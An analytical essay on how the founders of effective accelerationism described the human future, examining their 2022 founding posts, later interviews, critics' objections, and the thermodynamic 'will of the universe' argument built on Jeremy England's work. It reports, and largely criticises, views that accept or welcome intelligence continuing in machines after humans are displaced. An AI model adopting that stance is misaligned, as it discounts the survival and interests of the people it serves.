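# What the Founders of Effective Accelerationism Have Said About Human Survival and Replacement

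## The speakers, and what "human survival" can mean

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement for faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence. A few pseudonymous Twitter users started it in May 2022, half as a joke, and by late 2023 some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors supported it. Its founders have described the human future in ways that are hard to reconcile. In July 2022, two of them wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, meaning the physical material a mind runs on, such as neurons rather than silicon. After Forbes identified the best-known founder in December 2023, he described to wider audiences a future in which humans augment themselves with AI and live alongside it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have reworded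 the same view. To tell which, we need to know who said what to whom, and what "human survival" meant each time.

### The founders and their allies

Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. He worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. In a February 2024 live audio session, preserved as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), Verdon traced the movement back to 2021. He said that secret work at Google's research arm, Google X, had left him isolated, and that he began joining Twitter's audio rooms at three in the morning to find like-minded people.

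The people he met there included Bayeslord, who wrote the July 2022 notes with him. Bayeslord's interest was more political than cosmic. In another live session, on 3 March 2023, Bayeslord recalled reading a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how a single dangerous invention might destroy civilization. In Bayeslord's paraphrase, Bostrom's remedy was a world government with total surveillance. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," Bayeslord said, according to a rough transcript of the session, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

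The name came from a third user, Swarthy (@zestular, or "Zesty"). According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, a fourth user, Jayden (@creatine_cycle), tweeted at the end of May 2022 that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and Swarthy replied "effective accelerationism". Swarthy also published the first essay, on 31 May. By the session of March 2023 he had dropped out of the conversation ("He's lost to the wind", one speaker said), so the man who later gave the interviews did not write the first manifesto.

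The investors who joined later committed themselves to less. The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that by September 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* also lists Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill among the technologists whom the movement attracted. A profile tag is weak evidence of what someone thinks about human extinction. Andreessen told the founders in March 2023 that he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He said he wanted faster growth because fifty years of stagnation had held back human welfare and soured politics, and he asked whether that was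 e/acc. "Nailed it," Beff answered. Tan was similarly practical in a December 2023 tweet, which Xenogothic (2023) quoted with some amusement in *Effective Accelerationism*, writing "We care deeply for creating as much human abundance as possible." Neither man was discussing what should happen if abundance no longer included humans.

### Effective altruism, Nick Land and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members came to think that advanced AI might kill or disempower humanity, and that preventing this is among the most valuable things anyone can do. They became a large part of the field of AI safety. The founders of e/acc called such people "doomers" and "decels" (for decelerationists), and parodied EA in their own movement's name. They also rejected EA's advice about money. "Giving money to charity is a waste," @BasedBeffJezos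 wrote in a post that Mother Jones quoted, arguing that it is better to invest in a start-up because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does.

Their case against AI safety was mostly about power. Verdon argued in March 2023 that people who want to control a complicated system must first suppress its variety, and that a civilization without variety stops adapting. He wanted many different parties to control many models, with markets selecting among them. In the February 2024 session he said that if only governments and large firms had powerful AI, they could use it to steer everyone else, and that people would need a personal AI outside those institutions' control to resist. He also had a personal reason. On both occasions he spoke of suicides among people he knew of, which he blamed on the pessimism of the doomers.

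Someone can hold all of these views and still care a great deal whether humans survive. A person who thinks that central control of AI is the greater danger to humanity will oppose much of what AI safety advocates ask for, for humanity's sake. The New Atlantis reported that both founders repeatedly said they supported work to align AI with human welfare. Hostility to AI safety is therefore poor evidence of indifference to human extinction, though critics have often read it that way. In the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one commenter calls Beff's version of the philosophy "completely anti-human", but this is the commenter's inference, not something Beff said.

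The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, chiefly the work of the British philosopher Nick Land. He treats capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process that reinforces itself and moves too fast for humans to judge. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, warned readers that they would probably be too slow to deal with the question coherently. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) reproduces a passage in which he predicted that "the human species will define this ultimate terrestrial event as a problem", and that accelerationists would tend to laugh.

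In March 2023, Andreessen and a speaker named Amjad tried to explain Land to the audience. Amjad said that, on Land's view, the "techno-capital machine" has its own logic and may not run for humanity's benefit. Andreessen added that people are the machine's slaves in such a picture, though he did not know whether Land would still say so. In describing how e/acc differs, Amjad said the machine "keeps giving", and Andreessen added, "It's actually good." e/acc thus kept much of Land's description but judged the machine to be good. Andreessen plainly meant good for people, whose lives growth had improved. Land's description does not guarantee that the machine will benefit people, so anyone who borrows it needs a separate reason to think so.

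### Four things that might survive

"Humanity will survive" can mean that people now alive will survive, either by escaping a catastrophe or by living far longer than anyone does today. It can mean that the human species will survive, which requires only that some biological humans always exist. It can also mean the survival of descendants who have merged with machines through wearable devices, implants or uploaded minds, whether or not their ancestors would recognize them. Some speakers mean that consciousness and intelligence will survive in any form.

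Some of these kinds of survival are possible without the others. The species has outlived everyone born before 1900, and a few thousand people who uploaded their minds might outlive the species. If people now alive, the species or merged descendants survive, so does consciousness, but consciousness could also continue in machines after the last human had died. That outcome is replacement, whether the machines killed people or people slowly stopped having children. In coexistence, humans live alongside independent AI systems, so the species survives, but the term doesn't specify whether humans would be partners, dependents or a remnant on a reserve.

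An invented sentence such as "Consciousness will spread to the stars" could come true in very different ways. Medicine might stop ageing, so that people born in the 1990s board the ships themselves. Everyone now alive might instead die at the usual age, and their distant descendants might settle other planets in ordinary bodies. The sentence would also be true if the travellers were uploaded minds in a suitcase-sized probe, or machines with no human past, whether the humans who built them were prospering at home or had been dead for a thousand years. Audiences will tend to assume the version they like or fear most. Replacing "consciousness" with "civilization", "life" or "intelligence" doesn't remove the ambiguity, because none of those words has to refer to humans. "We" is worse because it sounds as if it refers to humans, even though it doesn't have to.

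The sentence is also only a forecast. A speaker may predict an outcome, accept it, prefer it or work for it, and these are different attitudes. A linguist may predict that a small language will die out and be sorry about it. She accepts its death if she would do nothing to stop it, or if she thinks something else is worth the loss. She may prefer that it die out because she believes the speakers' children will be better off with a larger language, or she may work for that outcome by running schools that forbid the old one. Someone who only predicts replacement by AI may be as alarmed as any doomer. Someone who predicts it, expects faster AI development to bring it on, and speeds up that development anyway has at least accepted it, whatever he says about his preferences.

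Defenders of e/acc have conflated these, as have its critics. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the "smears" of people who say the founders would be fine with a murderous AI. The commenter wrote that Beff does not expect such a thing, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. The complaint is partly fair, since accepting that minds can run on silicon does not commit anyone to killing people. The defence is weaker, because the fact that a world would be worse is no reason to expect that it won't happen. And valuing the amount of consciousness is a reason to oppose an AI that leaves the universe empty, but not to oppose one that replaces eight billion human minds with a trillion machine minds.

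### What would count as a change

A speaker's position shifts when he changes which outcomes he values or accepts. If he changes only his wording, emphasis or forecast, he has restated the same position. For example, suppose a man says that it does not matter whether humans or machines inherit the future. His position has shifted if he later says that he would oppose a future without humans even if its machines had richer minds. If he instead says that humans will keep pace by joining with AI, so the question need not arise, he may be sincere, but his position has not shifted if he would still accept replacement should that forecast fail.

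The informative statements are therefore those in which a speaker has to choose between more intelligence in the universe and the continuation of humans. His description of a future in which both flourish doesn't show which he ranks higher. An explicit withdrawal of an earlier claim would be even better evidence. A new reassurance on a subject he had never addressed is weaker, because he may have held that view all along.

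E/acc includes several people, so a shift in view can only be shown by comparing one person's statements over time, such as Verdon's or Bayeslord's. Tan speaks of human abundance and Beff (Verdon) of leaving biology behind, but this difference doesn't show that either has changed position. The 2022 notes also distinguish between members of the movement. They apply the word "post-humanists" to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", which leaves the rest free to disagree.

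### Essays, live audio, tweets and interviews

An essay is the best guide to a position its author was willing to stand behind, because the author chose the words and could correct them. The founding essays still call for some caution. The Jezos and bayeslord (2022) notes of 10 July have two authors, who called them "quickly put together", and readers cannot always tell whose view a line expresses. Bayeslord said in March 2023 that the founders had been too busy for long rebuttals, so they just put the principles out, and then found that "minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area". In the same conversation, Beff described e/acc as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". People who write to spread a mood leave gaps, and it would be a mistake to fill them with a hidden wish for extinction or a hidden concern for humans.

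Live audio is good evidence of what the speakers took for granted, because it records them thinking aloud and answering one another, but the transcripts are poor evidence of exact wording. The typist of the March 2023 session left gaps and could not name every speaker. The software that transcribed the February 2024 session turned "Beff Jezos" into "BEF jailers". In the diyhpl.us transcript, Verdon claims "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". Eight months earlier, he and Bayeslord had contrasted e/acc with transhumanism, the project of improving humans through technology. He may have been speaking loosely, or the typist may have added the slash.

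Tweets are the hardest sources to use as evidence. Beff admitted to The New Atlantis that his launch announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". A joke can express a real opinion, but it isn't enough to show that the speaker holds one. The most quotable lines are also often second-hand. In an October 2022 tweet preserved on Know Your Meme, a user called Daniel reported that "an e/acc guy" at a meetup had told him the point was "letting the robots win and murder us". Taken literally, this is a clear case of working for replacement, but it comes from an unnamed man quoted by someone who was making fun of him.

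Another difficulty is that some posts are missing. Verdon said in 2024 that Twitter had locked him out of his first account, @BasedBeff, after he wrote that Covid came from a laboratory. Some of his earliest tweets survive in screenshots and archive copies, often without the surrounding conversation. The author of a missing post may have regretted it or may have lost access to his account, so its absence isn't evidence that he changed his views unless he says why he deleted it.

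In a long interview, a host can press a speaker to make the choice that essays and tweets avoid. Most of Verdon's long interviews date from after Forbes named him, when, as Fortune (2023) noted, he began to speak on podcasts under his own name. By then he also had a company to represent and listeners who had never heard of e/acc. The name he used, his medium and his audience all changed within a few weeks, and any of these changes could have softened his language without changing his opinions.

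The two audio sessions allow a partial check, because they are the same kind of event, one before Verdon was unmasked and one after. He told much the same story in both, about bleak times, the power of memes and the danger of central control. He spoke of a weapon "of positivity" in 2023 and of memetic warfare "for the betterment of humankind" in 2024. The later phrase is warmer towards humans, but he was explaining why he had started a movement, and nobody had asked him whether humans had to survive.

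## What the founding posts of 2022 said about humans

E/acc had two founding texts. Swarthy published the first on 31 May 2022, and the Internet Archive saved a copy on 2 June. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published the second, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July. These essays were the only place to learn what the movement thought about humans, because Beff's launch tweet in May did little more than name the movement and invite people to join "this new endeavour". According to The New Atlantis, several users replied to the tweet by asking what e/acc was.

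### Swarthy's post and the "next-generation lifeforms"

Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, published shortly after Forbes named Verdon, quotes an e/acc "manifesto" without naming its author. None of the quoted sentences come from the Notes. Beff and Bayeslord referred their readers to "the original post by Swarthy", so that post is the most likely source, although some later accounts credit all four early users with the movement's first post.

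The manifesto's stated aim was "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity" and, after that, "the ability for emergent consciousness to flourish". The technocapital singularity is Nick Land's idea of a point at which capitalism and AI together grow beyond anyone's ability to contain them. Emergent consciousness arises from a complicated system and could be human or not, so the aim covered the survival of consciousness in any form.

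The manifesto may still have left a place for humans. In Santiago Cortés's paraphrase, it called on people to build systems of stewardship that would ensure the survival of "not just human consciousness" but of whatever consciousness came next. If the paraphrase is accurate, human consciousness was to be preserved too, which is closer to a promise than anything Beff and Bayeslord wrote in July. But the author also held that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", and it is hard to see what stewards could do for humans if an unstoppable process threatened them.

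The most alarming phrase of 2022 probably first appeared in the same post, Swarthy's of 31 May. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race* (an Indian newspaper's title for his column of 10 December 2023), wrote that the founders wanted to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness, creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". He took the words from a manifesto that the founders had posted "last year", and named Bayeslord and Based Beff Jezos among the founders. A blog summary from the same day, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023), named the same two as the writers of the movement's newsletter. That points to the Notes, but the line is not there. It fits much better with the manifesto that Santiago Cortés quoted, which is also about new consciousness arising from technology.

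If Swarthy alone wrote the line, it is weak evidence of Verdon's or Bayeslord's views, although they recommended his post. Swarthy had left the conversation by March 2023.

Roose described this as the founders' goal, but the word "goal" is his, not theirs. The fragment he quoted starts at the verb, so it doesn't show whether Swarthy was predicting new lifeforms or planning to make them, or what would happen to the existing ones. Roose's remark that most people "want to keep the life-forms we already have" suggests that the new ones would displace them. That may be right, but it is an inference. Wolves still exist even though people bred dogs from them, but there are far fewer wolves than dogs.

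### Leaving the biological substrate

The Notes are a long list of short points. Beff and Bayeslord began with a physical theory of why life exists, then described companies, states and markets as larger organisms made up of many agents, and reached the human future only towards the end. Apart from "transhumanism" and "post-humanists", they used the word "human" or "humanity" just four times, and each time they presented what is human as a limit on something else. Two of these are complaints about "human-interpretable" models, which they thought too simple for steering a civilization. In another, they did not want intelligence anchored to "the human form", and in the last they warned against keeping "humanity and civilization in our current state".

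The founders' best-known line is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which they wrote was "in contrast to transhumanism". The line expresses indifference between two futures with equally intelligent minds, one of neurons and one of silicon. Someone with that view would accept either future, but need not want biological minds to disappear. The line also concerns what minds are made of rather than which species they belong to, so it allows for humans merging with machines. A woman whose mind ran on a computer would have left the biological substrate and might still think of herself as human.

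Comparing the founders with transhumanists makes that gentler reading harder to defend. Many transhumanists look forward to uploading their minds, so the founders had no reason to disagree with them about minds running on silicon. But transhumanists start from humans and ask how to improve them, while Beff and Bayeslord seem to have dropped the requirement that future minds begin as people.

The founders wrote that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" consider "ourselves post-humanists", and forecast that to reach the stars, consciousness "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates". To transduce a signal is to convert it from one physical form into another, as a microphone turns sound into electric current. The converted signal keeps something of its source, which suggests uploaded people. But the founders wanted to convert "the light of consciousness/intelligence", and an AI that had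 learned from human writing might carry that light even if no particular person survived. The requirement also applies only to those who travel to the stars, not to those who stay home, so someone who cared only about humans could agree with the forecast.

The founders also promoted the transduction they forecast, writing that working directly on technologies for it was "one of the best ways" to speed up the growth of civilization and intelligence. At least one of them therefore works toward that outcome. The pronoun "ourselves" might include Bayeslord or refer only to Beff (Verdon), the only post-humanist they named. The Notes recommend separate posts that Bayeslord had recently published, but mark no line as Bayeslord's alone. The passage is therefore good evidence of Verdon's views and weaker evidence of Bayeslord's. A LessWrong commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*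 chose the same lines to give readers Beff's views "from himself".

A less famous point is kinder to humans. The founders wrote that to maintain life and intelligence, "we should seek to acquire substrate-independence" and look for energy beyond the solar system. The word "we" suggests a merger with machines, in which people move their minds onto sturdier hardware and no longer depend on a single planet. But the founders' goal was to preserve life and intelligence in general, so it would still be met if humans failed to make the move and machines succeeded.

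### Geocentrism and evolutionary forks

The last part of the Notes is a set of "counter-points" to people who wanted to slow technology down and to "AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Beff and Bayeslord began by predicting that higher forms of intelligence "will be naturally statistically favored", because they help organizations find and use resources. This is an odd reply to someone who fears that smarter machines will outcompete humans, because he already believes it. It would comfort him only if he wanted intelligence to win whether or not it was human.

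They wrote that treating transhumanism as "the only moral path forward" is "an awfully anthropocentric view of intelligence", and that people will probably look back on such views as we now look back on geocentrism, the belief that the sun and planets circle the Earth.

In the founding posts, humans do not rank first, and what matters is the survival of intelligence in any form. The comparison of human-centred ethics to geocentrism is weak support for this view, because astronomers corrected geocentrism by observation, and no observation could show that human lives matter less than people had supposed. After Copernicus, people still cared more about the Earth than about Saturn. The comparison works better as a charge of narrow-mindedness. People have often refused to give strangers moral consideration, and their grandchildren have been ashamed of it. Our descendants may feel the same about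 a refusal to consider machine minds. That would be a good reason to give machines a place beside humans, but not to let humans die out. Predicting that human-centred ethics will one day seem quaint adds little, since if machines are the ones looking back, they will have their own reasons to think so.

The next sentence comes closer to a real choice between humans and intelligence. The founders wrote that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive if the aim is to increase "the amount of intelligence in the universe". They plainly accepted that aim, having just named the growth of intelligence as the thing to work for, so they would give up the human form where it conflicts with increasing intelligence. This doesn't quite rank intelligence above humans, because an uploaded person has lost the human form but may still exist. The founders would not hold other minds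 back for the sake of human bodies, but they did not say whether they would give up the last humans to get more minds.

The founders came nearest to accepting replacement when they argued from evolution. If every species among our ancestors had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself", they wrote, our own intelligence and civilization would never have emerged. In programming, a fork is a copy of a project that is developed separately while the original continues. If AI is a fork in that sense, humans continue too.

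The comparison with evolution leaves open whether humans would survive alongside their successors. One reader objected under the Notes that evolution does not kill off the old species to make a new one, and that many related species share the Earth today. Chimpanzees and humans are both alive, but their common ancestor is extinct, and so are the Neanderthals, who lived at the same time as our own species for many thousands of years.

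Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that humans are themselves an evolutionary fork. We are glad that nothing stopped us from existing, and Beff and Bayeslord asked readers not to stop whatever comes next. They left out the ancestor's point of view. An early hominin who could foresee cathedrals and vaccines might admire them and still want her own kind to live. It is reasonable for a species to fear a fork that is likely to be fatal to it, and the alarmists had already said this about AI.

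The founders followed this with the only line that treats humanity as something to look after. They warned that keeping humanity and civilization in "a static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Someone who believes this may want faster technology for humanity's own sake, since a species that stops advancing might be unable to handle a plague or an asteroid. But the founders didn't say what kind of failure they meant. Few of the people they were answering wanted a static world, and the transhumanists certainly didn't.

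### Zombies

Another counter-point concerns zombies, the philosophical term for beings that behave as if conscious but experience nothing. Beff and Bayeslord wrote that there was "no need to worry" about creating highly intelligent zombies, because conscious forms of intelligence would have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over them.

*Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on what people mean by human extinction, reads this as a reply to the "uninhabited worlds" described by Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which advanced technology carries on with nobody there to experience anything. If that is right, the founders shared one of the doomers' fears but thought it unlikely to come true. They offered the reassurance because they cared whether the future would contain any conscious experience. Their forecast therefore also reflects a preference for consciousness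 in any form.

The founders gave little support for the forecast. Earlier in the Notes, they had supposed that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, in "a simple phase transition", much as water turns to ice below a certain temperature. If so, a very intelligent zombie cannot exist, and there would be none to outcompete. If zombies can exist but lose, consciousness must help a mind compete, and the founders did not explain how. One reader asked why optimization should need experience, and whether a mind wouldn't save energy without it. This is a good objection, because the founders themselves measured success by how well energy is captured and used.

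The founders' assurance that machines would feel something also misses what most people are worried about. If humans are gone, whether anyone is left to experience anything depends on whether machines are conscious. Machine consciousness also matters a good deal if humans survive but machines come to outnumber them by millions to one. Either way, the founders had in mind a future that belongs mostly to machines.

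### What the founders left out

In the Notes, Beff and Bayeslord did not call for anyone to die or write that humans ought to make way, but they did not promise humans a place either. By the end of 2023, Business Insider had run a headline, reproduced in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023), saying that the movement "doesn't care if humans are replaced by AI". The founders' indifference to the biological substrate comes close to that, but the headline goes further than they did, because they never discussed a future without any humans.

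The strangest gap in the counter-points is that the founders offered no reply to the alarmists' main claim, that advanced AI might kill everyone. They could have argued that machines would have no motive to kill people, or that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Instead they argued that intelligence will win, that a preference for humans is parochial and that the winners will be conscious, all of which an alarmist could accept without becoming any less afraid.

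The founders wrote little in these posts about people now alive. They wrote nothing about curing ageing, or about what would happen to someone who declined to be uploaded. They also didn't mention alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, but this is weak evidence that they were hostile to it. In a statement that The New Atlantis quotes without a date, Bayeslord asked never again to see "a single tweet" claiming that e/acc opposed such work, and called it "reliability engineering". But a reliable machine does what its makers intend, and Bayeslord didn't say in that statement whether they would intend humans to last.

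The founders could also have used their case against central control to argue for keeping humans, but they did not. That case rested on the value of variety, and a civilization of humans and machines is more varied than one of machines alone. However, the competition they favoured works by eliminating the variants that lose. Elsewhere in the Notes, they described capitalism as sending resources to the organizations that are useful to civilization as a whole, which benefits humans only while they are useful.

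### What readers objected

Some people criticized the movement without discussing its claims. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the technology industry, complained of the founders' "fanaticism + god complex", The New Atlantis reports. Readers who commented under the Notes were more specific, and several criticized the phrase "will of the universe". The founders used the phrase to mean a supposed physical bias towards civilizations that capture more free energy, and they wrote that e/acc aims to follow it.

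One reader of Beff and Bayeslord's post imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor spends the whole visit explaining how nitrogen cycles through an ecosystem. The reader asked whether anyone would find this persuasive, and someone replied "yes." The doctor's facts may all be correct, but they give the patient no reason to want to die. Likewise, a bias in physics towards some future would not by itself give humans a reason to welcome it.

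A second reader made the same complaint, arguing that if we should go along with whatever the universe favours, we should stop vaccinating people against viruses and knock down tall buildings because they resist gravity. This reader added that humans are also part of the universe, and they fight whatever threatens them. The reader expected to lose any economic competition with advanced AI, and so wanted a world without that competition. The reader proposed solving alignment first and then, if people still liked the idea, giving 99 per cent of the universe to superintelligent machines and leaving one per cent for humans. The reader thought a thousand years of careful discussion would be a smaller loss than even a small chance of filling the universe with the wrong thing.

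The same reader accused the founders of believing in utility monsters, imaginary beings that benefit so much from resources that, if only total benefit mattered, we ought to exterminate humanity to feed them a little more. The accusation fits the Notes fairly well. If the aim is to increase intelligence in the universe, and machines can produce more of it than humans can from the same energy, every human uses energy that a machine would use better.

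The fullest answer came from another reader, presumably not one of the founders, since the reader refers to the author as "he". On this reader's interpretation, e/acc values expanding life, broadly defined as anything that captures free energy to preserve itself, and does not ask people to let things happen because the universe wills them. The reader said a virus that wiped out humans would be bad because humans have the best chance of taking life to other planets. The reader conceded that a thousand years of discussion sounded fair, but worried that some other disaster might destroy civilization in the meantime. The reader also thought the founders had made AI look too simple, since an AI would need a deep drive to reproduce itself, and DNA-based life has a very long head start.

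This is a better case for humans than any the founders made in the Notes, and it would justify a great deal of effort to protect them. But it values humans for their ability to spread life. Once machines could do that equally well, a virus that killed every human and spared the machines would, by this reasoning, do very little harm.

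## Whether the thermodynamic argument gives humans a place

Beff and Bayeslord offered the "will of the universe" as a finding of physics. If physics favoured a future with humans in it, the founders' indifference to the biological substrate would matter much less, since following the universe would keep humans alive anyway. Their argument is scattered over many points of the Notes. Put in order, it has four premises:

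1. Matter that receives a supply of energy tends to take on forms that capture more of that energy and dissipate it.
2. Life is such a form, and so is intelligence, which helps living things find more energy.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilizations.
4. We should follow that tendency and speed it up.

To dissipate energy is to turn it from a useful form, such as sunlight or sugar, into waste heat. This raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out. Although things like animals are orderly, they speed up disorder. Prisco (2024), in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, explained this by comparing the world to a bedroom that would get untidy slowly if left alone. In the analogy, the universe puts a messy teenager in the room to speed this up.

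### What Jeremy England proved

The founders credited the first premise to Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) derives the least heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. The derivation starts from the fact that the more heat an event releases, the less likely its reverse is, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with the heat. For example, a book sliding across a table stops because friction turns its motion into heat. For the reverse to happen, the table's atoms would have to turn that heat back into motion by pushing the book the other way, which is possible but extremely unlikely.

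England applied this to a replicator, meaning anything that copies itself. During a short time τ, the chance that the replicator makes a copy is about gτ, and the chance that the new copy falls back into its raw materials is about δτ. When we divide one by the other, τ cancels. The result is an inequality:

Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs_tot is the total entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant, that a replicator and its surroundings produce when the replicator makes one copy. Each replicator copies itself at rate g and reverts to exactly the materials it came from at rate δ, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a replicator copies itself a million times faster than it reverts, ln(g/δ) is 13.8, so making each copy must produce at least 13.8 units of entropy.

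In an earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), England applied the idea to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. He calculated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments suggested that the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so a DNA version that copied itself as quickly would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction can supply. For the same amount of heat released, the more durable molecule therefore has to grow more slowly.

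The inequality limits how fast a replicator can grow. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015), who rederived England's underlying relation by another route, wrote that a replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". More dissipation allows faster growth but does not guarantee it, and some things that dissipate heat, such as kettles, do not replicate at all.

The inequality may not even set a ceiling on growth rates. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) extended it to a population of n replicators and found that making each copy would have to produce at least ln(g/δ) + ln n of entropy. That minimum rises without limit as the population grows, but the entropy actually produced by assembling one more molecule does not. He concluded that nothing can both copy itself and revert to its raw materials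 at fixed rates per individual.

Real organisms avoid the contradiction because they don't decay back into their raw materials. A dead bacterium becomes debris rather than sugar and oxygen. But its death and replication are then separate processes, and no general law ties their rates together. When Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli* into the inequality, the minimum was 7.6 units of entropy per division. England had estimated that the bacterium actually produces about 330 billion, so the inequality holds but explains nothing about how bacteria grow.

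### Which futures become likely

The founders wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. This is a claim about which of several futures will happen, so it needs more support than a limit on growth. England's inequality compares copying only with its reverse. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, made the same point about dissipative adaptation, England's name for the tendency in the first premise. Marsh wrote that a path that absorbs energy is favoured over the same path run backwards, but not necessarily over a completely different path from the same start.

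England's group did compare different futures in a later paper, the one to which the Notes link. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a system that could end in either of two states, A or B. In simplified notation, their result is:

ln(p_A/p_B) = Δln Ω + Δln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

The left side compares the probabilities of the two outcomes. Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that qualify as the outcome, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage. The term r is the probability of getting back to the start in the same time, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat dissipated on the way to the outcome, divided by temperature, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

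If A and B differ only in Ψ, A is e^ΔΨ times as likely as B. This is the exponential favouring that the founders described, but it holds only when everything else is equal. Perunov and colleagues wrote that paths with the highest average dissipation are not, for that reason alone, predicted to be likely. They arranged their worked example, a single particle hopping between three positions, so that the other terms dropped out, which nobody can do for a planet. To compare a solar system of machines with one of machines and people, we would need all four terms for both, and r alone depends on every detail of chemistry, engineering and politics that might lead to either outcome.

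Dissipative adaptation also concerns how a system reached its state, and a system can absorb a lot of energy on its way to a state that absorbs little. England warned in 2015 that the likeliest outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A commenter quotes the passage under the LessWrong post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. The goblet absorbs energy from a sound until it breaks, and the shards absorb very little. Marsh cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which a toy chemical system similarly ended in states that absorbed energy less well than its earlier ones.

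The LessWrong post also tests the theory on planets. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. On the largest scales, black holes produce so much entropy that life's contribution is negligible. The writer imagines a civilization that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and then prevents two small black holes from merging near an inhabited system. This would prevent more entropy than the civilization could produce in many times the present age of the universe, making it counterproductive if the goal is to increase entropy.

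The founders would presumably answer that they never wanted black holes. Early in the Notes they did write of converting free energy "to more entropy", but by the time they reached the will of the universe, they were writing of converting it "to utility". Black holes produce no utility, but England's equations do not contain any either. The preference for "greater and smarter civilizations" is thus one that the founders added to the physics. (Verdon's argument of 2025 and 2026 rests on persistence instead.)

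### From what happens to what should happen

Even if the universe did favour large, clever civilizations, the fourth premise, that we should therefore help, would not follow. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is don't imply what ought to be unless a value is among the premises. Readers of the Notes raised this objection with their examples of the cancer patient and the vaccines, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns on AI safety, pressed Verdon on it in 2024.

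The advice to follow the universe is also unnecessary if people have no choice. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the tendency towards greater civilizations to gravity, which a person thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose to disobey. If the tendency were that strong, nobody would need a movement to promote it. If people can resist it, they need a reason not to. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had listened to Beff and others in live audio sessions, reported that the speakers answered this objection by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That may be a reason to give up, but it is not a reason to be pleased, and the physics does not establish that we would lose.

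Beff made a better reply in a Twitter thread addressed to doomers. He first joked that "ought" just means "probable", and admitted that he was deliberately mixing up two meanings. He then argued that the meanings converge, and that in the long run people will call good whatever physics makes probable. On his account, people get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the value systems that last will be those that help their holders grow in number and power. He traced this kind of selection back to dissipative adaptation.

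This is a serious idea about where values come from, and some of it is surely right. But it predicts which values people will hold and does not show that those values are correct. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, were celibate and have almost died out. Their decline shows that celibacy makes a sect hard to sustain, but not whether the Shakers lived well.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with indifference to humans. If values survive by helping their holders grow, a human culture that insists on human survival is more likely to last than one that hurries its members towards replacement. Beff could answer that machines might take up e/acc's values and carry them further than people ever could, though that would not be a success for the people who first held them.

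The founders could have avoided this difficulty by openly stating a value, for instance that more intelligence in the universe is better than less, and using physics only to work out how to achieve it. Many people would find that value attractive. But the case for keeping humans would then depend on the chosen value, and intelligence could increase without there being more people.

### Where humans might come in

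The descriptive premises don't mention humans. People qualify as driven matter, life and intelligence, but so would a machine that captured energy and used it to build more machines. The word "we" in the fourth premise refers to humans, but only as the ones who are supposed to do the accelerating.

The thermodynamic argument protects humans for now, because no machine civilization could yet run without them, but e/acc wanted to speed up the technologies that would end that dependence.

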